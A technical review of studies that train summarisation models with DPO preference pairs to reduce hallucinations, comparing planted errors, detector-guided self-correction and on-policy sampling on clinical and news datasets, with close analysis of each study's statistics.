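The doctor and two medical students who checked ten samples of this data judged that 54% of GPT-4's edits meant to do harm did so, as did 33% of GPT-3.5's. Of these edits, about 71% of each model's omissions did harm, compared with 35% of GPT-4's additions and 19% of GPT-3.5's. When the models were trying to improve a summary, about half of the additions helped, compared with 12% of GPT-4's omissions and 8% of GPT-3.5's.

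Mishra and colleagues infer that the GPT models are worse at identifying incorrect information than correct information. Their prompt may partly explain this, because it asked the models to omit inessential words rather than to find false ones.

The experts also compared whole summaries. They preferred the damaged version to the reference about 7% of the time, whichever model had damaged it, so nearly all the labels for those pairs were right. But they preferred the "corrected" version to the small model's original only 27% of the time when GPT-4 had made the corrections, and 33% when GPT-3.5 had. If the experts' choices are sound, about seven in ten of the correction pairs had reversed labels.

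Another of the paper's examples suggests why. The small model had written general advice for a patient recovering from heart surgery. GPT-4 added a sentence naming the operation, which the doctor found useful, and deleted an instruction to keep creams and lotions off the wound. GPT-3.5 also deleted a warning not to drive for about a month. The doctor counted neither deletion as an improvement. The hospital note mentions neither creams nor driving, so both deletions would count as improvements under a strict faithfulness check. The experts were choosing the better discharge instructions, and sensible advice can improve instructions even if nothing in the note supports it.

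Ten samples are also very few, and the experts often disagreed. Agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For whole summaries, it was above 0.7 on the damaged versions but only 0.37 and 0.33 on the corrected ones. Agreement on GPT-4's individual damaging edits was 0.13. The figure of seven in ten is therefore evidence that correction can go badly wrong, but it is a poor estimate of how often that happens.

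### Training on the edited pairs

Mishra and colleagues trained two models with DPO, using 5,000 notes for training and 128 for testing. They also tried SALT, a loss that treats the edited words separately. The table gives the results for pairs that GPT-4 edited. UMLS-F1 measures medical-term overlap, and the last column shows how often two medical students preferred the DPO model's summary to the SFT model's for factual accuracy.

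| Model | Training | UMLS-F1 | Wins over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | SFT | 31.8 | – |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | DPO, damaged references | 34.8 | 78% |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | DPO, corrected summaries | 33.6 | 72% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | SFT | 35.5 | – |
| Llama 2 (7B) | DPO, damaged references | 36.8 | 60% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | DPO, corrected summaries | 33.0 | not reported |

The damaged references helped both models, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain is in faithfulness. The reference is the preferred text in every pair, and UMLS-F1 measures similarity to the reference. ROUGE, which also measures that similarity, rose from 38.0 to 40.5 for Llama 2. GPT-4 also rated the summaries for factual consistency, and Llama 2's average rose from 6.48 to 6.71 out of 10, but GPT-4 was told to count missing facts as well as unsupported ones, and the students also looked for both.

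With only 50 comparisons, a 60% win rate is 30 wins to 20, and a fair coin would do at least that well about one time in ten. GPT-2's 78% win rate, or 39 wins to 11, is much harder to explain by chance.

The correction pairs made Llama 2 worse than SFT alone. Its UMLS-F1 fell to 34.5 with GPT-3.5's corrections and to 33.0 with GPT-4's, which should have been better. The same kind of pairs improved GPT-2, so wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to a small model's summaries were too simple to help a larger one. GPT-2 was trained on corrections to the kind of summary it wrote itself, whereas Llama 2 was trained to prefer lightly corrected text from a weaker model, even though it could already write better summaries after SFT.

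### Planting errors in controlled amounts

In *TrueBrief*, researchers at JPMorgan planted varying numbers of errors in news summaries. The errors either contradict the source or add information that isn't in it. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

Their program damages a reference summary in two stages. First, standard software picks out the named entities, and a language model replaces them with values that are close but wrong. Then Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases some of the sentences. The researchers invited it to add relevant details to each one but did not ask for false ones. Since it saw only that sentence, it could not check the details against the source. In the invented note, the first stage might change "amoxicillin 500 mg for five days" to "amoxicillin 50 mg for eight days", and the second might add "with physiotherapy to speed recovery".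 The altered dose and duration are intrinsic hallucinations, and the physiotherapy is an extrinsic one.

Their faithfulness score is the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o classified as supported by the source. When the researchers tested it on summaries that people had already labelled, the clean ones averaged 0.97 and the hallucinated ones 0.81. This gap of only 0.16 gives a sense of scale for other differences in the score.

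For the 0.5B model, the score depended on the kind and amount of damage. SFT scored 0.73, and DPO on pairs with only swapped entities did no better, at 0.71. Adding a light paraphrase (one sentence) raised the DPO score to 0.77, while adding a heavy paraphrase (half the sentences or more) left it at 0.71. Training with both gave 0.74.

Worse summaries make worse training material, and the researchers think this is because heavy rewriting draws the model's attention to style. This could happen through the weight DPO gives each pair. *TrueBrief* used a beta of 0.5, at which a gap of 6 between the log-ratios cuts a pair's weight to 0.05. If the paraphraser has written 30 tokens of the dispreferred summary, the model can open that gap by lowering each token's log-probability by only 0.2, for example from a probability of 0.50 to 0.41. It could do so by learning to avoid the paraphraser's phrasing,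 and the pair would almost stop influencing training before the model had learned anything about the false details. When the summaries differ by only a few words, the model has fewer ways to tell them apart, and most of those ways involve the facts.

The researchers also tested whether training on several bad summaries per source works better than training on one. They made three for each source, with increasing amounts of paraphrase, and tried three ways of using them. The first averaged the three log-ratios inside the DPO loss, the second compared the preferred summary with all three at once, and the third treated them as three separate pairs. On the 0.5B model these scored 0.74, 0.73 and 0.74, against 0.77 for ordinary DPO with one dispreferred summary. The researchers conclude that fewer dispreferred summaries are better. But two of the three summaries were heavily paraphrased, which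 had already proved unhelpful, so the experiment does not show that three lightly damaged summaries would be worse than one.

The advantage over SFT also shrank as the models grew.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Even the gain at 0.5B is uncertain. An appendix gives the SFT score as 0.75 instead of 0.73 and reports a standard deviation of 0.04 for DPO's 0.77, which would make DPO's advantage half the standard deviation. The differences between using one and several dispreferred summaries fall within the same range, as does the effect of beta. In a preliminary test on the 1.5B model, beta values from 0.2 to 0.8 gave scores between 0.634 and 0.651, with no consistent trend.

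The gains may disappear in the 3B and 7B models because these models made few errors to begin with, rather than because of their size. They had little room to improve and made few of the mistakes found in the damaged summaries. Results from clinical notes, where larger models still make many errors, help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Letting a detector guide the corrections

A faulty summary is a more useful starting point if the model being trained wrote it. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models correct their own summaries of hospital notes from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, made each pair as follows.

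1. The model summarises the note for the patient.
2. A detector marks passages that the note does not seem to support.
3. The model rewrites the summary, removing or correcting the marked passages and checking the rest against the note.
4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a fixed limit.

The first draft becomes the dispreferred summary and the final revision the preferred one. After DPO on these pairs, the model should write the better version on its first attempt, without a detector.

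In *RAG-HAT*, Song and colleagues (2024) had used a similar design for systems that answer from retrieved documents. They trained a detector to describe each hallucination, had GPT-4 Turbo correct the text using those descriptions, and then used DPO to train on the original and corrected versions. They report fewer hallucinations and better answers. A stronger model wrote their corrections, whereas Seethakantha and colleagues left the rewriting to the model itself.

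Seethakantha and colleagues tested two detectors. One, MedCAT, links medical terms in the note and the summary to standard vocabularies and flags terms that appear in only one of them. The other was a language model with written instructions for labelling errors. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary then counted the hallucinations. The table compares the untrained model, SFT on doctors' own discharge instructions, revision with MedCAT but no training, and DPO on pairs from MedCAT-guided revision.

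| Type of error | Untrained | SFT | Revision only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported conditions | 8 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedures | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsupported medications | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Other unsupported content | 10 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Contradicted facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 57 | 25 | 15 |

DPO roughly halved the errors, while SFT nearly doubled them. The doctors' instructions plausibly explain the increase under SFT. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues point out in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) that doctors may mention things they never documented, things documented in another part of the record, or changes made just before the patient left. As with the journalists' sentences in XSum, a model trained on such text learns to add details that are not in its input.

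Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced such details by hand in 100 training summaries. Llama 2 70B averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after SFT on the originals and 1.55 after SFT on the cleaned versions, while the number of key facts it missed hardly changed. Training on cleaner text can therefore reduce hallucinations without any dispreferred summaries. Seethakantha and colleagues did not report SFT on their revised summaries, so the difference between 57 errors and 15 could come from the revised texts, the training method or both. Their comparison shows that doctors' instructions are poor examples to imitate, but not how much DPO adds to SFT on better ones.

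All of the improvement from DPO came from reducing unsupported content, which fell from 21 errors to 7. Contradicted facts stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors. This is puzzling because revision did fix contradictions, cutting them to 1 with MedCAT and to 2 with no detector. Some of the training pairs must have contained these corrections, yet training on them did not reduce contradictions in summaries of new notes.

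One possible reason is that a model can learn a general habit of adding fewer unsupported details, which will help with almost any note. To avoid a contradiction, the model has to read a particular value correctly in a particular note, and seeing 500 mg restored in one summary gives it no information about the next patient's dose. But with only eight errors in each count, chance could also account for much of the pattern.

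Seethakantha and colleagues do not state how many notes they tested, but the number was probably 20. Their benchmark contains 20 source notes, according to *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The clinicians' average quality ratings are also consistent with multiples of 1/40, as they would be if two people had each rated 20 summaries. If there were 20 notes, the untrained model averaged 1.45 errors per summary and the DPO model averaged 0.75.

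If errors occurred independently, a difference as large as that between 29 and 15 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Errors tend to cluster, since one bad summary can contain several, so the evidence is weaker than that. Seethakantha and colleagues also reported the best of the DPO models they trained, which makes a lucky result more likely.

They had a single clinician check two smaller models. Errors by Llama-3.2-3B fell from 26 to 13, a larger relative reduction than *TrueBrief* found at any model size. Errors by Gemma-3-4B fell only from 15 to 13, a difference well within chance. Size does not explain which models improved, since Llama-3.2-3B is the smallest of the three and Llama-3.1-8B, which also improved, is the largest. Both had made more errors before training (26 and 29) than Gemma (15). In *TrueBrief*, too, the models with the fewest errors improved least.

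### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Some pairs come from correcting mistakes that a model made in a summary, and others from using a program to insert errors. Huang and colleagues' objection that artificial errors often don't resemble real ones applies to the second method.

Training on pairs whose errors the model would almost never make can lower the DPO loss while leaving the model's summaries much as they were. Suppose the correct dose is 500 mg, and the model gives 50 mg a probability of 0.2 and 5 kg a probability of 0.0001. Cutting either probability to a tenth lowers the log-likelihood by the same 2.3, so the two changes add equally to the margin. But the first makes the model 18 percentage points less likely to write 50 mg, while the second lowers the chance of 5 kg by less than a hundredth of a point.

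Most direct evidence on how realistic synthetic errors are concerns factuality checkers. *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination benchmarks by Belikova and Rykov (2026), warns that synthetic errors may reflect the procedure that made them, so success on them need not carry over to natural errors. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) measured this problem in news summaries. Checkers trained on synthetic errors scored above 90 on new synthetic errors, but on real summaries of XSum articles they did little better than a checker that always gives the more common answer. Further training on synthetic errors did not necessarily make them better at finding natural ones.

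*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) reported more mixed results. The researchers deleted facts from conversations between patients and clinicians, so that summaries contained claims the remaining text did not support. A detector's performance on these induced errors did not reliably predict its performance on natural ones, so they can be misleading as a test. However, the researchers also used the induced errors to develop new detectors based on language models, which generalised well to real clinical hallucinations.

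A checker and a DPO model both have to separate good summaries from bad ones, but the DPO model also has to write them, which gives a more direct test of transfer. SYNFAC-EDIT and *TrueBrief* both scored their trained models' own summaries, which contained no planted errors. The improvements for GPT-2 and, less certainly, the 0.5B Qwen model suggest that what a model learns from planted errors can transfer to natural output.

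How much transfers probably depends on whether the program inserts the kinds of error that models make. Replacing one name or number with another usually produces a contradiction, but only 8 of the 29 errors by the untrained Llama-3.1-8B were contradictions. The rest were unsupported additions, as were nearly all the hallucinations in the XSum references that Maynez and colleagues studied. A program that only swaps entities would therefore miss most of these models' errors, which fits *TrueBrief*'s finding that swaps did not help until the researchers added unsupported detail. In the clinical results, DPO removed additions but left contradictions in place. Pairs with swapped values might help with those, but none of these studies combined the two.

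Belikova and Rykov describe benchmarks that take a middle course by creating conditions in which a model is likely to err and then letting it write freely. One benchmark withholds the context needed to answer a question. Summary pairs could be made the same way by hiding the line containing the dose and putting the model's guess in the dispreferred summary. The error would then be the model's own, but the pairs would overrepresent the guesses it makes when information is missing.

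### What each direction can teach

People who build pairs by inserting errors can include as many dosing errors as they like. When pairs are made by correcting the model's summaries instead, each type of error appears only as often as the model makes it. Llama-3.1-8B made one unsupported medication error in a set of probably 20 notes. At that rate, 5,000 notes would yield about 250 pairs containing such an error, and a rarer but more dangerous mistake might hardly appear at all.

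The two directions also miss different errors. When an editor damages a doctor's summary, any unsupported fact already there usually remains in both versions. If the doctor mentioned a drug that isn't in the note, training on the pair does little to make the model more or less likely to mention it. This is better than SFT, which would raise the probability of the unsupported fact, but it doesn't stop a model from adding such facts if it already does so. Correction can, provided the detector flags them.

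Errors that the detector misses stay in both summaries, so the pair provides no training signal about them. If the detector wrongly flags a supported statement and the model deletes it, DPO trains towards the summary without it. Seethakantha and colleagues tried to guard against this by telling the model to keep flagged text that proved accurate and to add important facts that were missing. Their pairs can therefore reward completeness as well as faithfulness. Clinicians rated the relevance of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries at 3.23 out of 5 before training and 3.90 afterwards, so the model does not seem to have reduced its errors simply by leaving out important information.

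Of these researchers, only Mishra and colleagues tried both inserting errors and correcting them on the same task. Inserting errors worked better, but this is weak evidence about correction in general. The editors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old models and worked without a detector, and for Llama 2 they were correcting a weaker model's summaries. Seethakantha and colleagues changed the editor, the detector and the model that wrote the faulty summaries at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most to their success.

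## Pairs drawn from the model's own outputs

A model can write both summaries in a preference pair, with no editor. It summarises the same source several times, a program ranks the summaries, and DPO trains the model on a higher-ranked one and a lower-ranked one. If the model summarises the invented discharge note eight times, it might write 500 mg in six summaries and 50 mg in two. A pair with one of each contains an error that the model itself makes. Researchers call pairs on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy otherwise.

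When the model generates both summaries in a pair, the hard part is ranking them. A program can do this by checking each summary for errors or by following a rule about which decoding method tends to produce better summaries.

### Ranking by fact-checking or by confidence

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this method. Its tasks were writing short biographies and answering medical questions. Neither used a source document, so factuality meant truth about the world.

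For training, they sampled ten biographies of each of 288 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, all at temperature 1. They scored every response for truthfulness and paired it with every other response to the same prompt, preferring the one with the higher score and discarding ties. This gave up to 45 pairs per person and 15 per question, or up to 12,960 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers in total.

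One of the two scoring methods they compared was FactScore, in which GPT-3.5 splits a response into atomic claims and a smaller model checks each against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

The other method scored claims using only the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of the most common answer, so 14 answers of 1955 and six of 1953 would give 0.7. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 70% of the time are right about 70% of the time. The score rewards a model for keeping to subjects it knows, but it depends on the question and not on what the biography said, so a biography with the wrong year would score as well as one with the right year.

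The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response from Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DPO, ranked by FactScore | 19.3 | 2.8 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Ranking outputs by FactScore more than halved the errors and increased the number of correct facts. Ranking them by confidence nearly halved the errors in biographies but also reduced the number of correct facts, so the drop in errors came partly from the model generating fewer claims.

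FactScore's procedure also produced the fact counts in this table, which may favour the model trained on its rankings. In 100 comparisons with SFT, GPT-4 rated that model's responses more fluent only 33% of the time, compared with 75% for the model trained on confidence.

Later researchers selected pairs more strictly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which also deals with long answers, takes the pair with the widest gap in factual precision for each prompt. The gap must exceed 0.1, and the two lengths must be within about 10% of each other so that the model doesn't learn to favour shorter answers. For summaries of recorded speech, *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model generate two summaries, uses GPT-4.1 to pick the better one, and drops the pair if neither is clearly better.

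### Letting the decoding method pick the winner

Choi and colleagues wanted to avoid checkers because a model trained towards an imperfect metric can learn to score higher on it without becoming more faithful. Their method, model-based preference optimisation (MPO), always labels a beam-search summary as preferred over a randomly sampled one. It needs no scores because beam-search summaries are more faithful on average.

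They started from models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on the dataset and made one pair per source. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they drew the random samples at temperature 5, which produces text that is barely a summary. On TL;DR, GPT-J's beam-search summaries had an AlignScore of 89.2 and its random samples 24.7, so nearly all the labels must have been right. For Mistral-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they used temperature 1, and the samples scored 58.7 and 64.2 respectively.

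The table gives AlignScores for the trained models with beam search.

| Model | TL;DR, SFT | TL;DR, MPO | XSum, SFT | XSum, MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 89.2 | 91.6 | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.9 | 92.1 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Llama 2 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 65.8 | 67.3 |

Every model improved, but not by much. Switching Llama 2 from greedy decoding to beam search raised its TL;DR score from 77.7 to 84.9, far more than the 0.4 points from MPO. MPO may work partly by building the advantage of beam search into the model. After training, GPT-J's score with greedy decoding rose from 83.5 to 86.8, still below the 89.2 it had reached with beam search before training. But Mistral's greedy summaries scored 89.4 after MPO, higher than its beam-search summaries had scored before.

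Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the preferred beam-search summaries alone. MPO usually scored higher, by 1.7 points for GPT-J on TL;DR and 4.2 for Llama 2, but for GPT-J on XSum it scored 65.3 against 66.4 for fine-tuning. More SFT on human references sometimes beat MPO too, with Llama 2 reaching 87.9 on TL;DR.

Next they varied which decoding methods supplied the two summaries, using GPT-J on TL;DR.

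| Preferred | Dispreferred | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 89.2 | 26.7 |
| Beam search | Temperature 5 | 91.6 | 26.1 |
| Greedy | Temperature 5 | 90.6 | 26.9 |
| Temperature 5 | Beam search | 87.6 | 27.2 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 52.0 | 0.87 |

With the labels reversed, DPO trained the model to prefer near-gibberish to a good summary, yet its score fell by only 1.6 points. If the model learned much about faithfulness from these pairs, reversing them should have lowered the score far more. As with *TrueBrief*'s heavy paraphrases, the two texts in each pair probably differ so much that the model can lower the loss without learning about facts.

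When the model was trained to prefer beam-search summaries to greedy ones, its ROUGE-L fell to 0.87 out of 100, meaning that its output shared almost nothing with the reference summaries. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the paired texts. The beam-search and greedy summaries had a ROUGE-L overlap of 43.2, compared with 7.4 for beam search and sampling at temperature 5. Similar texts do cause problems for the DPO loss, for reasons related to likelihood displacement. But the labels were also less reliable, because a greedy summary is often as faithful as a beam-search one.

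### Near-identical summaries and two imperfect metrics

Ye and colleagues kept the similar pairs and changed the labels. They reasoned that small differences in wording would focus the training on facts. They tried pairing the best beam-search summary with the second-best candidate from the same search, and also with the greedy summary.

Ye and colleagues then scored both summaries in each pair with two metrics that need fairly little compute, the entailment metric SummaC and SBERTScore. SBERTScore turns sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close each summary sentence is to the nearest source sentence. The two scores are on different scales, so they recorded only which summary scored higher on each metric and kept the pair if the metrics agreed. This filter removed 27% to 37% of the 1,000 pairs they generated, depending on the model and dataset.

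The table compares AlignScores before training, after training with MPO's rule that the top beam-search summary is always preferred, and after training with the agreed labels. Each score after training is the better of two results, one from each kind of pair.

| Model | XSum, start | XSum, rule | XSum, metrics | TL;DR, start | TL;DR, rule | TL;DR, metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 62.0 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
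| GPT-J | 59.7 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The metrics' labels beat the rule in all eight comparisons. BART gained 24.7 points on XSum and matched a much newer model. LLaMA and DeepSeek gained between 0.7 and 2.6 points.

Much of BART's gain may be due to its poor starting point. BART and GPT-J were trained with SFT on XSum's references, most of which contain unsupported details, while LLaMA and DeepSeek summarised from a prompt alone. DPO may therefore have mostly undone a tendency, learned during SFT, to add such details. That would also explain how roughly 700 pairs could change BART so much, since correcting one tendency takes fewer examples than learning to get many separate facts right.

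DeepSeek improved least. It reasons at length before writing its summary, and Ye and colleagues suspect that errors in this reasoning added noise because the metrics scored only the summary.

### What the agreement filter adds

Ye and colleagues trained the newer models, LLaMA and DeepSeek, 16 times with labels from a single metric, and 12 of those runs ended below the starting AlignScore. When they used labels from both metrics and no filter, every model finished above its starting score, though sometimes by only 0.1.

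Removing the pairs on which the metrics disagreed improved 11 of 16 results. BART on XSum gained most, rising from 78.5 to 86.6 with pairs of beam-search summaries. But on TL;DR this filtering lowered the scores of both BART and GPT-J, by up to 1.9 points.

The rate of disagreement gives a rough idea of how accurate the labels were. Suppose both metrics are right with probability a and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

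agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

The metrics agreed on 71.4% of BART's XSum pairs, which gives each metric an accuracy, a, of about 0.83. The share of surviving pairs with the correct label would then be a² / 0.714, or 96%. For LLaMA on XSum, the metrics agreed on 62.7% of pairs, so each metric would be right 75% of the time and 90% of the surviving labels would be correct.

These estimates are optimistic. Both metrics give higher scores to summaries that stay close to the source, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which the filter does not catch. Nobody compared the labels with human judgements, and Ye and colleagues state in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) that they used no human annotators.

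### Accurate labels or similar summaries

The experiment with BART on XSum involves both explanations for MPO's collapse. In every row of the table, one summary in each pair is the best from beam search. Similarity runs from 0 to 100, and the last two columns give AlignScores after training. The 66.4 figure is from Choi and colleagues' own run.

| Other summary in the pair | Similarity | Rule: beam search wins | Labels from metrics |
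|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best from beam search | 94.0 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Greedy | 82.6 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Random sample | 34.9 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

With greedy summaries, labelling the pairs by the rule gave a score of 36.3, and labelling them with the metrics gave 86.1. The decoding methods were the same, so the difference must come from the labels or the filter, which removed some pairs. The filter cannot explain much of it, because labels from SummaC alone, with nothing removed, gave 81.7. A model can evidently learn a great deal from similar pairs when their labels are good.

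Similarity does not predict the damage under the rule either. The most similar pairs left BART's performance unchanged, while the less similar greedy pairs ruined it. GPT-J collapsed in Choi and colleagues' experiment but reached 92.3 on TL;DR with the rule and one of Ye and colleagues' two kinds of similar pair. Beam search may differ consistently from greedy decoding, for example in length, and a rule that always picks beam search would reward that difference in every pair, but neither study tested this.

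Whether similar pairs are better than dissimilar ones is less clear. Metric labels gave scores of about 86 with similar pairs and 72 with random samples, but the random samples were far less faithful and contained errors that BART would hardly ever make with beam search. Any of these differences could explain the lower score. A fair test would hold the quality and likelihood of the dispreferred summary fixed and vary only its wording, on more than one model and dataset.

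The results also depend on the test metric. AlignScore and SummaC both build on entailment, so a model trained on SummaC's labels may do well on AlignScore partly because the two metrics miss similar errors. BART's FactCC score rose from 65.7 to 83.3, which is reassuring, although FactCC is also an entailment classifier. The rule looks better on FactCC than on AlignScore, since it raised BART's FactCC score to 76.0 while AlignScore changed by 0.1. Both studies found that models trained on human preferences had lower AlignScores than their own models. Ye and colleagues' models did less well in ChatGPT's judgements of overall quality than on the factuality metrics.

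### The missing reference model

The loss that Ye and colleagues print is not quite the DPO loss. It uses the log-likelihoods of the two summaries without comparing them with a reference model:

L = −log σ(β [log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)])

The paper omits the first minus sign. This may be shorthand, since the paper calls the method DPO and doesn't mention leaving anything out. Training this way would affect the comparison between similar and random pairs.

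In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. Without a reference model, the starting margin depends on how likely each summary already is. Suppose beta is 0.1 and two beam-search candidates have log-likelihoods of −20 and −21. If the likelier one is preferred, the margin is 0.1 and the weight is 0.48, close to the ordinary value. But a random sample might have a log-likelihood of −80. If it is paired with the −20 summary and the metrics prefer the beam-search summary, the margin starts at 6 and the weight at 0.002, so the pair has almost no influence. If the metrics prefer the random sample, the weight starts at 0.998. A few odd labels could then outweigh hundreds of sensible ones, and BART's score of 72 would reflect the loss more than the pairs.

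### Choosing between easy and hard pairs

A beam-search summary and one sampled at temperature 5 make an easy pair. The preference label is almost certainly right, but the model can tell the two apart without learning anything about facts. Two candidates from the same beam search make a hard pair. They may differ in only one fact, but they are much easier to mislabel.

Suppose a checker's score for each summary has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 14. The checker ranks two summaries correctly 99.8% of the time if their true scores differ by 40 points, but only 58% of the time if they differ by 3.

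One remedy is to sample more summaries and choose two that differ widely in faithfulness but little in anything else. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) did this with hospital records from MIMIC-III. Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight summaries from each set of notes, and a second model labelled every claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records. A summary gained 1 point for each supported claim, and lost 3 points for each contradicted claim and half a point for each claim that the records did not address. It also gained a quarter of a point per claim, up to 12 claims, and lost points for repetition and for text about the summary itself.

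Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if it met all of these conditions.

- The preferred summary scored at least 2 points more than the dispreferred one.
- The two summaries differed by no more than six claims.
- The preferred summary had at most two flagged contradictions, and at most one that the checker flagged with high confidence.
- The dispreferred summary had at least one high-confidence flag.

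This left 1,513 pairs from 2,160 sets of notes. The checker was poor at judging single claims, and only about 29% of its high-confidence flags were right, but adding up many of its judgements gives a better label than relying on one. The dispreferred summaries averaged 4.8 flagged contradictions and the preferred ones 0.5. Even if only a quarter of those flags were right, the dispreferred summary would contain about one more real contradiction on average.

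The table shows the share of claims that the records contradicted, on notes from 20 new patients. GPT-4o was not used to make the pairs, so its column is the fairer test.

| Method | Contradicted, training checker | Contradicted, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
| SFT on preferred summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 |
| Best of eight, no training | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 |
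| DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 |

SFT on the preferred summaries changed little. These summaries were ordinary samples from the model, so imitating them mainly trains it to write as it already did. Seethakantha and colleagues did not compare SFT with DPO in this way, using the same preferred summaries for both methods and adding dispreferred ones only for DPO.

Two researchers who work on clinical text but are not clinicians compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote them. In their 100 judgements of faithfulness, they chose the DPO model 56 times and the untrained model 18 times.

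Liu and colleagues then changed how they made the pairs and trained a model on each version three times. When they drew two summaries at random and labelled them at random, GPT-4o marked 10.2% of the resulting model's claims as contradicted, compared with 7.4% for the full method. Removing the controls on length, repetition and claim count widened the gap in flagged contradictions within pairs from 4.3 to 4.8, but the resulting model was worse. GPT-4o marked 8.6% of its claims as contradicted, and its summaries were about five times as repetitive. Requiring a high-confidence flag made no clear difference.

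Pairs seem to be useful when the two summaries differ greatly in their facts but are roughly equal in style and length. The results with light paraphrasing in *TrueBrief* also fit this pattern.

The improvement was much smaller on records from 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. GPT-4o's rate of contradicted claims fell by less than a tenth, from 11.2% to 10.2%, while its rate of claims that the records did not address fell by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%. Clinicians in Seethakantha and colleagues' study saw a similar pattern after DPO.

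### The case for on-policy pairs

The most direct argument that hallucination training needs on-policy pairs comes from research on models that describe images. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) argues that a model's most common hallucinations remain common after off-policy training because the pairs do not contain them, so training never lowers their probability. In on-policy pairs, the dispreferred text contains the model's own hallucinations.

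The preferred text matters too, because the optimal model in the DPO derivation only reweights the reference model's outputs. An output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) concludes that DPO can barely learn a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the model's usual summary of the discharge note has a log-likelihood of −20, and a doctor's version, in an unfamiliar style, has −60. With beta at 0.1, the doctor's version needs a reward 4 points higher to become equally likely.

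Fine-tuning on the preferred texts before DPO reduces this problem. Tian and colleagues first ran SFT on all their sampled responses, which may explain why pairs sampled from one model also worked for training a related one. They describe the responses as samples from Llama-1, yet Llama-2 improved at least as much, with 57% fewer errors in biographies compared with 43% fewer for Llama-1.

A statistical argument also supports sampling new pairs during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study coverage, which measures how well the model that writes the pairs represents the ideal model's outputs. If each round of DPO brings the model closer to the ideal one, its next batch of pairs is more informative. They prove that, in the worst case, learning only from the starting model's samples takes a number of pairs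 proportional to 1/ε² to reach an error of ε. With new samples each round, the number grows with log(1/ε). Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore take 100 times as many pairs using only the starting model's samples, but about twice as many using new samples each round. The proof uses a simplified model and assumes that labels follow the true preferences, which no faithfulness checker guarantees.

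### What the comparisons found

Tian, Choi, Ye, Liu and their colleagues sampled the model's outputs once, before DPO began, in their main experiments. Such pairs gradually become off-policy as the model changes. *OViP* (2025), another study of image descriptions, attributes poor learning from fixed pairs late in training to this shift. Its best results came from hard negative examples constructed during training.

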